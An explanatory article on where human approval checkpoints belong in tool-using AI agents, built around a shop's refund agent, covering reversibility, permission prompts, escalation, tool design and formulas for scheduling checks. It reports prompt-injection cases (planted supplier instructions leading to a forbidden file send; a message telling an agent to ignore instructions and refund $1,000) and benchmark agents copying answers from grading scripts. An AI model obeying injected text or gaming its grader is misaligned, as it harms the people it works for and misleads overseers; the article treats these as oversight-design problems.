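# Where human approval should sit in narrow AI agents that use tools

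## What agents, tools and approval points are

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and carries them out through tools. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. A tool is ordinary software that lets it do something else, such as search a database, send an email or make a payment. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and update records. Because an agent's mistakes can cost money or destroy data, builders usually make it stop at certain points, called checkpoints, until a person has approved, corrected or refused its next action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people build these systems, describes the design question as where to place checkpoints and how much autonomy to grant between them.

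### The agent loop

A tool call is one request by the agent to run a named function with stated arguments, such as "refund order 81, $40". The model writes the request, and a surrounding program reads it, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call. Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The program can therefore always pause between the request and the action to wait for a person's approval.

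A customer writes to an online shop's refund agent that one of the lamps in order 81 arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, finds two lamps at $40 each, calculates a refund of $40, pays it and emails the customer. The agent's job scope is the tasks it is allowed to do and the data and tools it is allowed to use. This agent's scope is narrow, since it can only read orders, pay refunds and write to customers.

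Even an agent this narrow can make mistakes when it has the right facts. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes customer-service agents that retrieve the correct record and later act on a stale or incorrect version of it. It also points out that a well-formed tool call can still break a company's rules, such as those on which payment method must receive a refund. The refund agent might refund both lamps, or send the right $40 to the wrong card.

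In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang distinguished agents from workflows. In a workflow, prewritten code fixes the order of model and tool calls, while in an agent, the model directs its own process and decides which tool to use next. Simon Willison welcomed the definition in a blog note of the same title, because most people who say "agent" seem to assume that everyone else shares their meaning. Schluntz and Zhang recommended the simplest system that does the job. They considered workflows better for well-defined tasks and agents better when nobody can predict the number of steps, but warned that an agent's autonomy brings higher costs and errors that can compound.

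The refund job is a borderline case between a workflow and an agent. Its steps nearly always come in the same order, so a shop could write them as a workflow. But customers leave out order numbers, or change their minds halfway and ask for an exchange, which favours an agent. The choice affects where the checkpoint goes. In a workflow, the builder can put a pause at a known place in the code, just before the payment. An agent may call the payment tool on its third step or its thirtieth, or call it twice, so the pause has to be built into the tool.

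### Which steps the shop can undo

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with an acceptable amount of effort or expense. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that change course mid-task, uses *irreversible* for any action for which "no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive". An action can therefore be irreversible even if it is physically possible to repair.

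In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) give a stricter account. They hold that an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever is responsible for the action can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change in the meantime. Where restoration fails, a further action may still compensate by reaching an acceptable equivalent at a known and limited cost. Their scale has five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible.

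In tests of some undo procedures, the existence of an undo command was weak evidence that an action was safe. When an agent edited a file and somebody else then edited it too, restoring the saved copy returned the file to its state before the agent's edit, which erased the other person's work in every trial.

For the refund agent, the steps sort themselves as follows.

| Step | What changes in the world | Can the shop undo it? |
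|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's request | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Look up the order | Nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Calculate the refund | Nothing | Yes, by calculating again |
| Pay the refund | Money leaves the shop | Briefly, if at all; after that the shop must recover the money |
| Email the customer | The customer learns of the refund | Only within seconds |

A refund can be hard for a shop to reverse. *Canceling a refund*, a help page from the payment company Stripe, gives the sender "a very short window" to cancel. After that the shop has to create a new charge, for example by sending the customer a payment link. Checkout.com's *Can a refund be canceled or voided?* rules out cancelling, though the company may be able to reverse a refund once it clears, and otherwise the shop can charge the same card again. By Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, an overpaid refund is probably hard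 to recover rather than compensable, since recovery can depend on the customer's cooperation. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical software, classes completed financial settlements as irreversible. This difficulty arises only when the agent pays too much, because if it pays too little the shop can send the rest.

Email is simpler. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* says users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* says a message can't be recalled after that. The email also makes the payment harder to take back, because the customer then has a written promise of the money.

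The lasting damage happens in the last two steps, but the mistake that causes it may happen in any of the first three. A checkpoint can fail because it comes too early for a reviewer to see the mistake or too late to stop the damage.

### Five places to ask a person

In plan approval, the agent lists its intended steps and a person judges them before the work starts. This can stop an agent that has misunderstood the job, such as one that plans a refund for a customer who asked for a replacement lamp. It cannot stop the $80 error, because nobody has calculated an amount yet. An approved plan also doesn't settle every later step, since the agent may have to revise it when it finds something unexpected. People do seem to engage with plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents and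 only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Part of that gap must exist because most of the single-action requests are routine.

A permission prompt lets a person approve or reject a single tool call before it runs. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, described in its guide *Human-in-the-loop*, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent calls that tool, the program pauses and returns the pending call to a person, then resumes from the same point after the person decides. The program can save its state while it waits, so the answer may come much later. The developer can also write a condition so that only some calls to a tool pause. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents a similar feature in another popular toolkit, where the reviewer can also edit the call's arguments before it runs, such as changing an amount from $80 to $40. A rejection does not necessarily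 end the task. The model receives it as the result of its call and typically tries something else or reports that it could not go on, as Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains.

For the refund agent, an approval prompt just before the payment is well placed because the amount is known and the money has not moved. Whether the prompt works depends on what the reviewer sees. "Refund order 81, $80" looks reasonable to anyone who does not know that only one lamp broke. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives a clearer example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. While working, the agent reads a supplier's note that contains planted instructions, and it later asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user did ask for a report to be sent to the auditor, and nothing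 in the request shows that sending this file is forbidden. A reviewer who judges each call separately cannot detect a violation that results from several permitted calls together.

Who gives permission also matters. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents, includes a rulebook for a retail agent much like this one. Before changing an order, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. The yes confirms that the agent has understood the customer, but it is a poor check on whether the shop owes the money, since a customer offered an $80 refund for a $40 lamp has little reason to object.

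Checkpoints at intervals stop the agent after a set number of steps, amount of time or amount of spending, regardless of what it is doing. Anthropic's toolkit has limits on steps and on cost, both off unless the developer sets them. Anthropic illustrates the step limit with an agent asked to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the files, then edits the code and runs the tests again. A limit of two steps would have stopped it just before the edit. The limit itself only ends the run, and it becomes a checkpoint if a person then reviews the work and decides whether it should continue. Interval checks suit long tasks, in which an agent can drift off task or repeat itself while costs grow. They do little for a refund, which takes only a handful of steps, because a stop after every ten steps would usually come after the money had been sent.

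Under escalation the agent works alone until a rule, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect) or the agent itself flags a case for a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a long technical guide, expresses one such rule as a formula. Slightly simplified, it is

escalate if and only if *p* < τ, or *a* ∈ *I*, or *c* > *B*

where *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest acceptable confidence, *a* is the action, *I* is the set of irreversible actions, *c* is the cost and *B* is the amount the agent may spend unsupervised. Applied to refunds, the formula has an awkward consequence. If the shop puts paying a refund in the set *I*, every payment goes to a person, and the confidence and spending limits no longer make any difference to payments. The rule has become a permission prompt. If the shop leaves payments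 out of *I* and sets *B* at $50, a person will see the $80 error and will not see $40 going to the wrong card, unless the agent happens to doubt itself.

The general weakness of escalation is that no person sees a mistake unless it sets off a trigger. The *τ²-Bench* retail agent hands a customer over to a human only when the request falls outside what it can do, so a wrong refund within its scope would go through unreviewed. Some systems put an automated reviewer in front of the human one. This is a model or program that approves or blocks tool calls in place of a person. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated reviewer blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and lets the agent try another approach. A person steps in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

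In an end review, a person checks only the finished result. This reviewer has more information than any other, with the request, order, amount and email all available together, and can spot the second lamp at once. But the payment has already gone out, so the shop can only ask for the money back and correct whatever caused the error before the next customer writes in. End reviews prevent harm only where the agent's product is still a proposal. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) mentions the coding agent Devin, which stops once at its plan and again at the pull request, a bundle of changes that a person can inspect before adding it to the main code. A bad change does no damage there until someone accepts the bundle. A shop could get the same protection by holding refunds in a queue overnight, though refunds would be slower.

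### What a checkpoint catches and what it costs

Two numbers describe how well a human or automated reviewer works. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer stops. Instead of the catch rate, engineers often report the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful or wrong actions that get through. Both the catch rate and the false alarm rate are needed, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but also stops every acceptable action.

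Suppose the refund agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong, and the reviewer has a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer stops 15 of the wrong payments and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Five wrong payments go out, and about three in four stops delay a refund that the customer was owed. If the agent made fewer errors, a larger share of the stops would be mistaken, even if the reviewer's two rates stayed the same.

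A reviewer who answers many similar requests may well become less careful, a decline in attention called approval fatigue. Anthropic describes it as the point at which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Many products let users reduce the number of requests with an allow rule, a setting that lets a whole class of tool calls run without asking, but each rule also removes a check.

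Approval also takes time. If a shop handles 300 refunds a day and each approval prompt takes one minute, reviewers spend five hours a day approving payments, and ten if the agent also asks before sending each email. Customers wait in the meantime, perhaps overnight if the reviewer has gone home. Each checkpoint takes time and attention and catches only some errors, so the shop has to decide which checkpoints are worth having.

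## Builders' experience with narrow jobs and clean tools

An agent needs fewer checkpoints if it can make fewer kinds of mistake. Since late 2024, companies that build agents have published a lot of advice on how to limit these mistakes. Most of them recommend giving the agent a small job and tools that are hard to misuse, and they reserve human approval for a few risky actions.

### What builders recommend

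In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, Schluntz and Zhang drew on the company's work with dozens of teams. They reported that the most successful teams had used simple patterns rather than complex frameworks, and that a single model call with the right documents and examples was often enough. For jobs that need several calls, they suggested fixed steps with a "gate" between them, where ordinary code checks that the work is still on track. In a refund workflow, a gate could compare the calculated refund with the price the customer paid and stop a $400 refund on an $80 order without involving a reviewer.

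Schluntz and Zhang also wanted builders to put as much effort into an agent's tools as software companies put into interfaces for people. Their main example is Anthropic's coding agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The agent made mistakes with relative file paths after it changed folders, because these paths start from the current folder. Anthropic changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, and the errors stopped. Schluntz and Zhang call such changes poka-yoke, a term from Japanese manufacturing for designing a part so that nobody can fit it the wrong way round. A human reviewer would have been a poor substitute for this fix, because a request to edit "src/main.py" looks fine to anyone who doesn't know which folder the agent is in.

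OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) advises builders to start with one agent, add tools gradually and rate each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool can change anything, whether the change can be reversed, what account permissions the tool needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can trigger an automatic check or a pause for a person. The guide lists cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments among the actions that need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but it does not specify how much confidence is enough. It also recommends handing over to a person after repeated failures, for instance when the agent still can't understand a customer after several attempts.

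*12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025) argued for giving agents much smaller jobs, of 3 to 10 steps or perhaps 20, inside a larger conventional program. Most builders Dex had talked to had given up on long-running loops, because after 10 to 20 turns the agent got into a mess it could not recover from. He had also found that most products sold as agents were largely ordinary code with model calls at a few well-chosen points. Dex works at HumanLayer, which sells software for human approval.

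The release agent at Dex's company works this way. After a person accepts a code change, ordinary code installs it on a test system and runs the tests. The agent then takes over and proposes releasing the front end, the part of the software that users see. In Dex's example, a person refuses and asks for the back end first. The agent proposes the back end, gets approval, then proposes the front end again and gets approval for that too. The reviewer makes three decisions, each about one named action, and the model mainly turns a plain-language objection into a new order of steps.

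Dex complained that many toolkits could not pause after the model chose a tool and before the program ran it. Without that pause, a builder has to keep the task waiting in memory and risk losing it, limit the agent to harmless work, or let it act without approval and hope it makes no mistakes. The OpenAI and LangChain toolkits now offer the pause. Dex's limit of 20 steps applied to the models of early 2025, and he expected builders to give agents broader jobs as models improved.

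All this evidence is testimony, and none of these builders describes comparing the same agent with and without a narrow job. Anthropic decided which teams counted as successful, and a team whose simple agent failed had less reason to talk about it. HumanLayer also profits when builders want approval steps. Testimony can still show that a particular failure happens and why. The file path case is convincing because the cause is clear and the errors ended when Anthropic removed it. But builders can't work out from such cases how often their own agents will fail, or how many approvals they can safely drop after narrowing the job.

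### One database tool or three refund tools

Narrow jobs follow the security principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its work requires. Limiting the refund agent's access in this way reduces the reviewer's work.

Suppose the shop's payment system pays every refund entered in a database table. The builder could give the agent one general tool, `run_sql`, which runs any command in SQL, the standard language for databases. The agent can use it to look up order 81 and enter a refund. It can also enter the wrong amount or card, enter the refund twice, or read another customer's address. If the agent leaves out the condition that limits a change to order 81, it may alter every order in the shop.

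The builder could instead write three tools:

- `read_order` takes an order number and returns the items, prices and payment method. It cannot change anything, and its code only returns orders that belong to the customer who wrote in.
- `preview_refund` takes an order number and a list of items. Ordinary code adds up the prices. No money moves, and the agent gets back a description such as "one of two lamps, $40, to the original card", with a preview number. Programmers call this kind of rehearsal a dry run.
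- `pay_refund` takes only the preview number. It finds the amount and card in the stored preview, rejects any item that the shop has already refunded, and holds every payment above a cap of $50 for a person.

| Mistake | With `run_sql` | With the three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a record while looking up an order | Possible | Impossible |
| Adding up the prices wrongly | Possible | Impossible, since code does the sum |
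| Paying the wrong card | Possible | Impossible, since the agent cannot name a card |
| Paying for the same lamp twice | Possible | Impossible |
| Refunding both lamps when one broke | Possible | Possible, but a person sees the $80 request |
| Refunding one lamp when neither broke | Possible | Possible, and at $40 nobody sees it |

If the builder has written the tools correctly, a reviewer no longer has to look for the first four mistakes. Preventing use of the wrong card is perhaps the clearest gain, because a spending limit alone would miss it. The remaining mistakes concern what happened to the lamps, which tool design can't establish.

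The cap limits what each mistake costs, but a payment below it can still be wrong. If the lamps cost $20 each, a mistaken $40 refund for both would go out without review. A cap on single payments also doesn't limit the total. At 300 refunds a day, a tricked agent could pay out $15,000 without anyone's approval, so the shop also needs a daily cap.

Limits in code still hold when someone deceives the model. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. If the shop's only defence is a sentence in the agent's instructions, it works only if the model follows that sentence. `pay_refund` holds the payment until a person approves it, whatever the model has written.

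Separate tools also let the builder require approval for payments alone. If the builder marks `run_sql` as needing approval, a person has to read SQL and approve every lookup as well as every payment. A condition that stops only payments would have to recognise every way of writing one in SQL. With three tools, the builder can mark only `pay_refund`. If four in five refunds are below the cap, the reviewer's daily requests fall from 300 to 60, and the work takes one hour instead of five. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison between the command line and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It describes command-line access as all or nothing, and MCP as letting a builder set permissions for each tool and each user.

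Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (September 2025) recommends merging steps that often go together, such as finding a free time and booking a meeting, into a single tool. This saves the model work and does no harm when all the steps only read data. But a single `handle_refund` tool that looked up the order, calculated the amount and paid it would leave nowhere to put an approval prompt just before the payment, so the builder should merge the lookups and keep the payment separate.

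### Tool number, overlap and description

An agent can also choose the wrong tool, which a reviewer then has to notice. Several teams have measured how the set of tools affects the agent's choice.

In *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, GitHub described cutting its coding assistant's built-in tools from 40 to 13. On coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, success rates rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. With the full set, the agent had ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and called unnecessary ones. GitHub put the other tools into four groups that the agent could open when needed. This is better evidence than testimony because GitHub tested the same models with both sets. However, GitHub chose the 13 partly from performance data, which would inflate the gains if the data came from the same benchmarks.

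Shorter lists also helped in another test. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compared a fixed shortlist of five tools with a list whose length varied by request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from the varying lists, which were shorter, and 87.1% of the time from the fixed ones. When the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the figures were 76.8% and 60.9%. In the largest collection, however, the fixed list contained the right tool slightly more often, 64.7% of the time against 61.9%.

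Other results give less support for removing tools. *InData* (2025) found that large models analysed data better with all 100 available tools than with only the ones each question required, while smaller models did better with the reduced set. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), removing two sets of irrelevant tools made no significant difference to GPT-5.3-Codex or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and removing the useful set lowered their accuracy. That experiment had only 25 runs for each model and set of tools, so each run accounted for four percentage points, and it could easily have missed an effect the size of GitHub's. When *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) enlarged a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500, accuracy did not consistently improve and sometimes fell, because near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, crowded out the right tool.

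Similarity between tools probably matters more than their number. OpenAI has seen some builders manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggled with fewer than 10 overlapping ones. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) also identified easily confused options as the main reason selection gets worse as a library grows. The refund agent's three tools are easy to tell apart. The agent would have more trouble if the shop added `adjust_payment` and `issue_credit`, because a request to "give me my $40 back" could plausibly fit either of them or the existing refund tool. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) found the same confusion between partly overlapping tools. It also found that performance declined as a task required more tools, most steeply between three and five, which gives some support to Dex's preference for short jobs.

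Descriptions matter because the model chooses a tool by its name, description and list of arguments, without seeing its code. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers, which are packages of tools that anyone can publish. They found repeated tool names in 73% of them, wrong explanations of an argument in 3,449 and no account of what a tool returns in 3,093. When they altered descriptions in a controlled test, stating clearly what a tool is for had the largest effect on the model's choice, at 11.6%, followed by accuracy at 8.8%. When several servers did the same job, the model chose one with a good description 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. These figures measure which tool the model picks, not how many more tasks it would complete.

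Small changes to a tool's wording can prevent errors that a reviewer might miss. Anthropic recommends calling an argument `user_id` instead of `user`, so that the model does not supply a name where the tool expects a number. If a refund tool had an argument called `amount` and the payment system counted in cents, the model might enter 40 for forty dollars, and the customer would receive 40 cents. Claude also kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, until Anthropic rewrote the search tool's description. The company tests such changes on tasks it did not use while making them, to guard against a description that only suits the examples its author had in mind.

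### Teams that prefer a general tool

Some builders have had the opposite experience. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (2025), by the web hosting company Vercel, describes an internal agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The agent had 17 specialised tools for jobs such as searching the catalogue and checking a query's syntax. Vercel replaced nearly all of them with a shell, a program that runs typed commands, and let the agent read the documentation files directly. The post describes a single remaining tool, but its sample code still includes a second one for running database queries.

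The new agent answered all five test questions, compared with four for the old one, and average time fell from 275 seconds to 77. One extra answer is weak evidence of higher accuracy, but the gain in speed is large. Vercel attributed the success to files that were already well organised, and warned that messy data would only produce "faster bad queries". Anthropic has also moved in this direction, and its *Agent Harness Design* recommends building on general tools that Claude already knows well, such as a shell and a text editor, and setting boundaries in the surrounding program.

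Controlled experiments support these builders. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same office tasks with different tools. On 174 tasks in a simulated software company, the agents scored 67–69% with only a shell and 45% with a catalogue of 60 specific tools. The gap was smaller on 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, where they scored 45–49% with the shell and 40–41% with specific tools. Adding the specific tools to the shell made no detectable difference.

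*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the gap. On 729 tasks across three business platforms, agents that could use a shell through a terminal succeeded 73–79% of the time, while agents with publicly available catalogues of mostly narrow tools succeeded 33–39% of the time. Much of the difference came from missing tools. On the platform ServiceNow, the catalogue's 83 tools offered no way to do 210 of the 330 tasks. But even on the kinds of task that every agent had the means to do, agents with narrow tools succeeded 52–60% of the time, compared with 73–79% for agents with a terminal. A tool for reporting an incident, for example, might accept a handful of details where the platform accepts dozens.

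The researchers then tried a single tool that could send any request to the platform's programming interface, without a shell or access to files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded on 73.5% of tasks, compared with 72.7% for the terminal. The advantage therefore came mostly from being able to make any request, which doesn't require a shell. A builder who wants approvals can also sort this tool's requests by method. By web convention, a GET request only reads data, so a program can let GET requests through and hold the others for approval. This works only as far as the platform follows the convention.

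Narrow tools can still beat some general ones. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), an agent that searched a large collection of task-specific tools outscored one that used a web browser by 5.39 points and cost $2.06 less per task. Bechard and colleagues, however, found that browser agents did far better than agents with narrow tools, probably because the catalogues in their study lacked tools for much of the work.

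Coverage is a smaller problem for the refund agent, because the shop has one job and can write tools for all of it, whereas the benchmarks contain hundreds of different tasks. The shop can still get the details wrong. If `preview_refund` accepts only whole items, the agent cannot take $10 off a scratched lamp and has to refund the full $40 or pass the case to a person. A builder can find such gaps by reading the cases the agent hands over, then extend the tool to cover them.

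### Approving what a shell does

A general tool may raise the success rate and still make approval harder. In the simulated company, Mak and colleagues found that a typical shell call contained four commands, and 94% of calls combined or chained operations. On the banking, consulting and law tasks, a typical call was 12 lines long, and about two-thirds of calls contained loops or conditions. A reviewer would have to read a short program and work out its effects before approving such a call, whereas "refund one of two lamps, $40" takes a moment to check. Neither Mak's team nor Bechard's asked people to approve the calls, so it is unclear how many more mistakes reviewers would miss.

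An agent with a shell can also reach things the builder never thought about. While Mak and colleagues were developing their tests, agents with a shell found the benchmark's public grading scripts and copied answers from them. Some read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of messaging the coworkers. The researchers blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the final runs.

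Bechard and colleagues consider it weak protection to allow an agent only certain commands. In their terminal agent's work on ServiceNow, 97.3% of calls used curl, a program that sends web requests. A rule allowing curl would let the agent pay a refund as well as read an order, and an agent without curl could write a short script to do the same thing. They would rather limit the account that the agent logs in with, for example by giving it read-only rights, so that the platform rejects anything else. They also propose an intermediary program that keeps the password from the agent and logs and filters its requests. They did not test these measures, and their own agent could read its login details.

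A narrow catalogue can lack tools that the agent needs. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent with narrow tools needed data that no tool offered, so it used its existing tools to create code on the platform's server and ran it. A catalogue with even one broad tool allows broad actions, and here the missing tools led the agent to take one that was harder to audit than a simple lookup.

Mak and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the model writes a program that can only call approved tools. This used fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for, than calling the same tools separately. It scored broadly the same as separate calls and mostly well below the shell. Mak and colleagues recommend the shell where a company can isolate it, and the restricted program where security or legal rules require a fixed list of tools. A builder using the restricted program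 could still require approval for `pay_refund`, since the program would have to call that tool to move any money.

The shop could also divide the work by what each tool can change. Vercel's data agent had read-only access to the company's records, so a bad query could give an employee a wrong answer but could not alter the data. The refund agent could read this customer's orders and the shop's policies through a shell in an isolated system with no network connection, and send money only through `pay_refund`. The reviewer would then see the payments but not the commands that led to them. None of these teams tested that arrangement on an agent that makes payments. The email tool would also need limits, such as a fixed recipient, because read-only access does not stop an agent from sending one customer's details to another.

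## Mathematical models of when a person should check

Even with careful tool design, an agent will make some mistakes that someone has to look for, such as a refund for a lamp that never broke. Looking takes time, so a builder has to decide how many checks to ask for and where to put them. This depends first on whether the agent can redo the work. A wrong formula in a draft spreadsheet takes a few minutes to fix, while a payment to the wrong person may cost the whole amount.

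### Work that the agent can repeat

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. The probability of completing *n* steps without a mistake is then *pⁿ*, which shrinks as *n* grows. Engineers call this compounding error. At 95% a step, the agent gets ten steps in a row right about 60% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at 99% a step, the chance of making no mistakes drops below half at 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasises that small improvements in *p* are valuable for the same reason. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps the agent can take before that chance drops to about half, from 69 to about 138.

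Now suppose a person checks the work at the end of each block, and the agent repeats the whole block if anything in it is wrong. A block that comes out clean with probability *pⁿ* needs 1/*pⁿ* attempts on average, just as a die needs six throws on average to show a six. Each attempt takes the time for the steps plus the time for the check, so

expected time for a block = (*n* × step time + check time) / *pⁿ*

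For a hypothetical job of ten steps, where each step takes 20 seconds and each check takes 10, the formula gives the following totals in seconds.

| When the person checks | *p* = 95% | *p* = 99% | *p* = 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 316 | 303 | 302 |
| After every two steps | 277 | 255 | 253 |
| After every five steps | 284 | 231 | 226 |
| Only at the end | 351 | 232 | 221 |

At 95%, a single check at the end is the slowest choice, because four runs in ten have to start over. At 99.5%, nearly every run succeeds the first time, so extra checks only add time. At 95%, checking every five steps instead of every two adds seven seconds, so a builder with only a rough idea of *p* will not lose much time.

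The time a check takes matters as much as the agent's accuracy. Ten seconds is reasonable for someone who is already watching the screen. But at 95% accuracy, if the person has to leave other work and each check takes 60 seconds, checking after every step takes 842 seconds, compared with 414 for checking every five steps and 434 for checking only at the end.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, solved the same formula for the best distance between checks. If *c* is the cost of a check measured in steps and β is −ln *p*, the best distance is

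*k* = ½ (√(*c*² + 4*c*/β) − *c*)

In the example, a check takes half as much effort as a step, so the agent needs a check about every three steps if it gets 95% of steps right, and about every ten if it gets 99.5% right. When mistakes are rare and checks take little effort, the formula gives about √(*c*/ε) steps between checks, where ε is the chance of a mistake on one step. An agent that makes a quarter as many mistakes therefore needs checks half as often. Engineers have long used this square-root law to decide how often a long computation should save its state.

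Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model made a mistake on 4.9% of steps. They counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The formula correctly predicted that, of the distances between checks they tried, 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would need the fewest calls in total. When a check counted as one call, it predicted a total of 24.4 calls, and they measured 24.2. The checker was a program that never made a mistake, which no human reviewer can match. The researchers also found that the model's error rate varied sharply across points in the calculations, so a single value of *p* was only an average.

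### Do mistakes really multiply?

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the compounding formula on 19 models working with simulated web services. It measured how often each model completed individual subtasks, then how often it completed chains of up to 20 subtasks. Multiplying the individual success rates predicted that 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains would succeed, but 74.4% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain could pass without every intermediate result being right. Wan and colleagues also think that success on different subtasks is correlated, since a model that handles the early parts of a system tends to handle the later parts.

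In 77% of their failed runs, the agent left every record in the correct state and then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. A person who stopped those runs halfway would probably have found nothing wrong. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the nine simulated systems, so the figure may not carry over to other work.

Other studies have found the opposite departure from the formula. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. Early mistakes may cause later ones, or hard tasks may produce both, an explanation that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* raises about observational evidence of this kind. A survey of the field, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), concludes that the independence of mistakes is a useful starting assumption and not an established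 law. It describes runs that tend either to go well or to go badly off course, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

This matters for checkpoints because two agents with the same overall success rate can need different treatment. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of its tasks, and so does an agent that always succeeds on 60 tasks out of 100 and always gets some step wrong on the other 40. The first agent only needs to try again, but the second will repeat its mistake until a person tells it what is wrong. The block formula assumes a fresh chance on each attempt, so it will badly underestimate how long the second agent takes.

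If trouble is concentrated in some runs, it also makes sense to check when there are signs of it. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks at fixed intervals with checks triggered by events in the run, using a large model as the checker. The fixed checks cost more per task on both benchmarks, and they also gave less accurate results on the benchmark with shorter tasks, of around ten steps.

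Checking every step brings little benefit for the added cost, even when the checker is a machine. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks unaided. When an automated checker chose among five candidate actions at every step, the agent solved 76.0% and took fewer steps, but the total cost rose to 2.32 times the original.

### Scheduling checks around how people find mistakes

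The block formula is harsh, because it throws away the whole block whenever one step is wrong. People usually look for the mistake and keep the good work that came before it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model around this behaviour. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of the participants went through the same cycle:

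1. Confirmation: the person looks at the current result and decides whether it is right.
2. Diagnosis: if it is wrong, the person goes through the steps from the beginning until they find the first bad one.
3. Correction: the person tells the agent what to change.
4. Redoing: the agent repeats the work from the bad step onwards.

The model estimates how long this cycle takes for every possible placement of the next check. Suppose the person knows that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next check comes after step *j*. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time still to come is

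*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no mistake) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first mistake at *m*) × [*D*(*m* − *i*) + *F* + *R*(*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time for a confirmation, *D* the time to inspect one step, *F* the time to explain the correction and *R* the time for the agent to redo one step. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*, given the best choice of later checks. The formula leaves out the first run of each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

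In words, the person has to confirm whether or not the block contains a mistake. If it contains none, the job continues from *j*. If the first mistake was at *m*, the person inspects the steps up to *m* and explains the problem, and the agent redoes the steps from *m* to *j*. The job then continues with only the work before *m* known to be right. Zhou and colleagues drop *F* when they compare schedules, because the person has to explain each mistake no matter when they find it.

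Suppose, for example, that two steps remain, each with an 85% chance of success, and that confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one minute. For a single remaining step, the expected time is *V* = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*), or 1.53 minutes, so checking after each of the two steps takes 3.06 minutes. With one check after both steps, there is a 15% chance that the first was wrong, which means inspecting one step, redoing both and repeating the two-step check. There is a 12.75% chance that the first was right and the second wrong, which means inspecting two steps, redoing one and then checking it as in the single-step case. The expected total is 2.39 minutes, so checking once is faster than checking twice.

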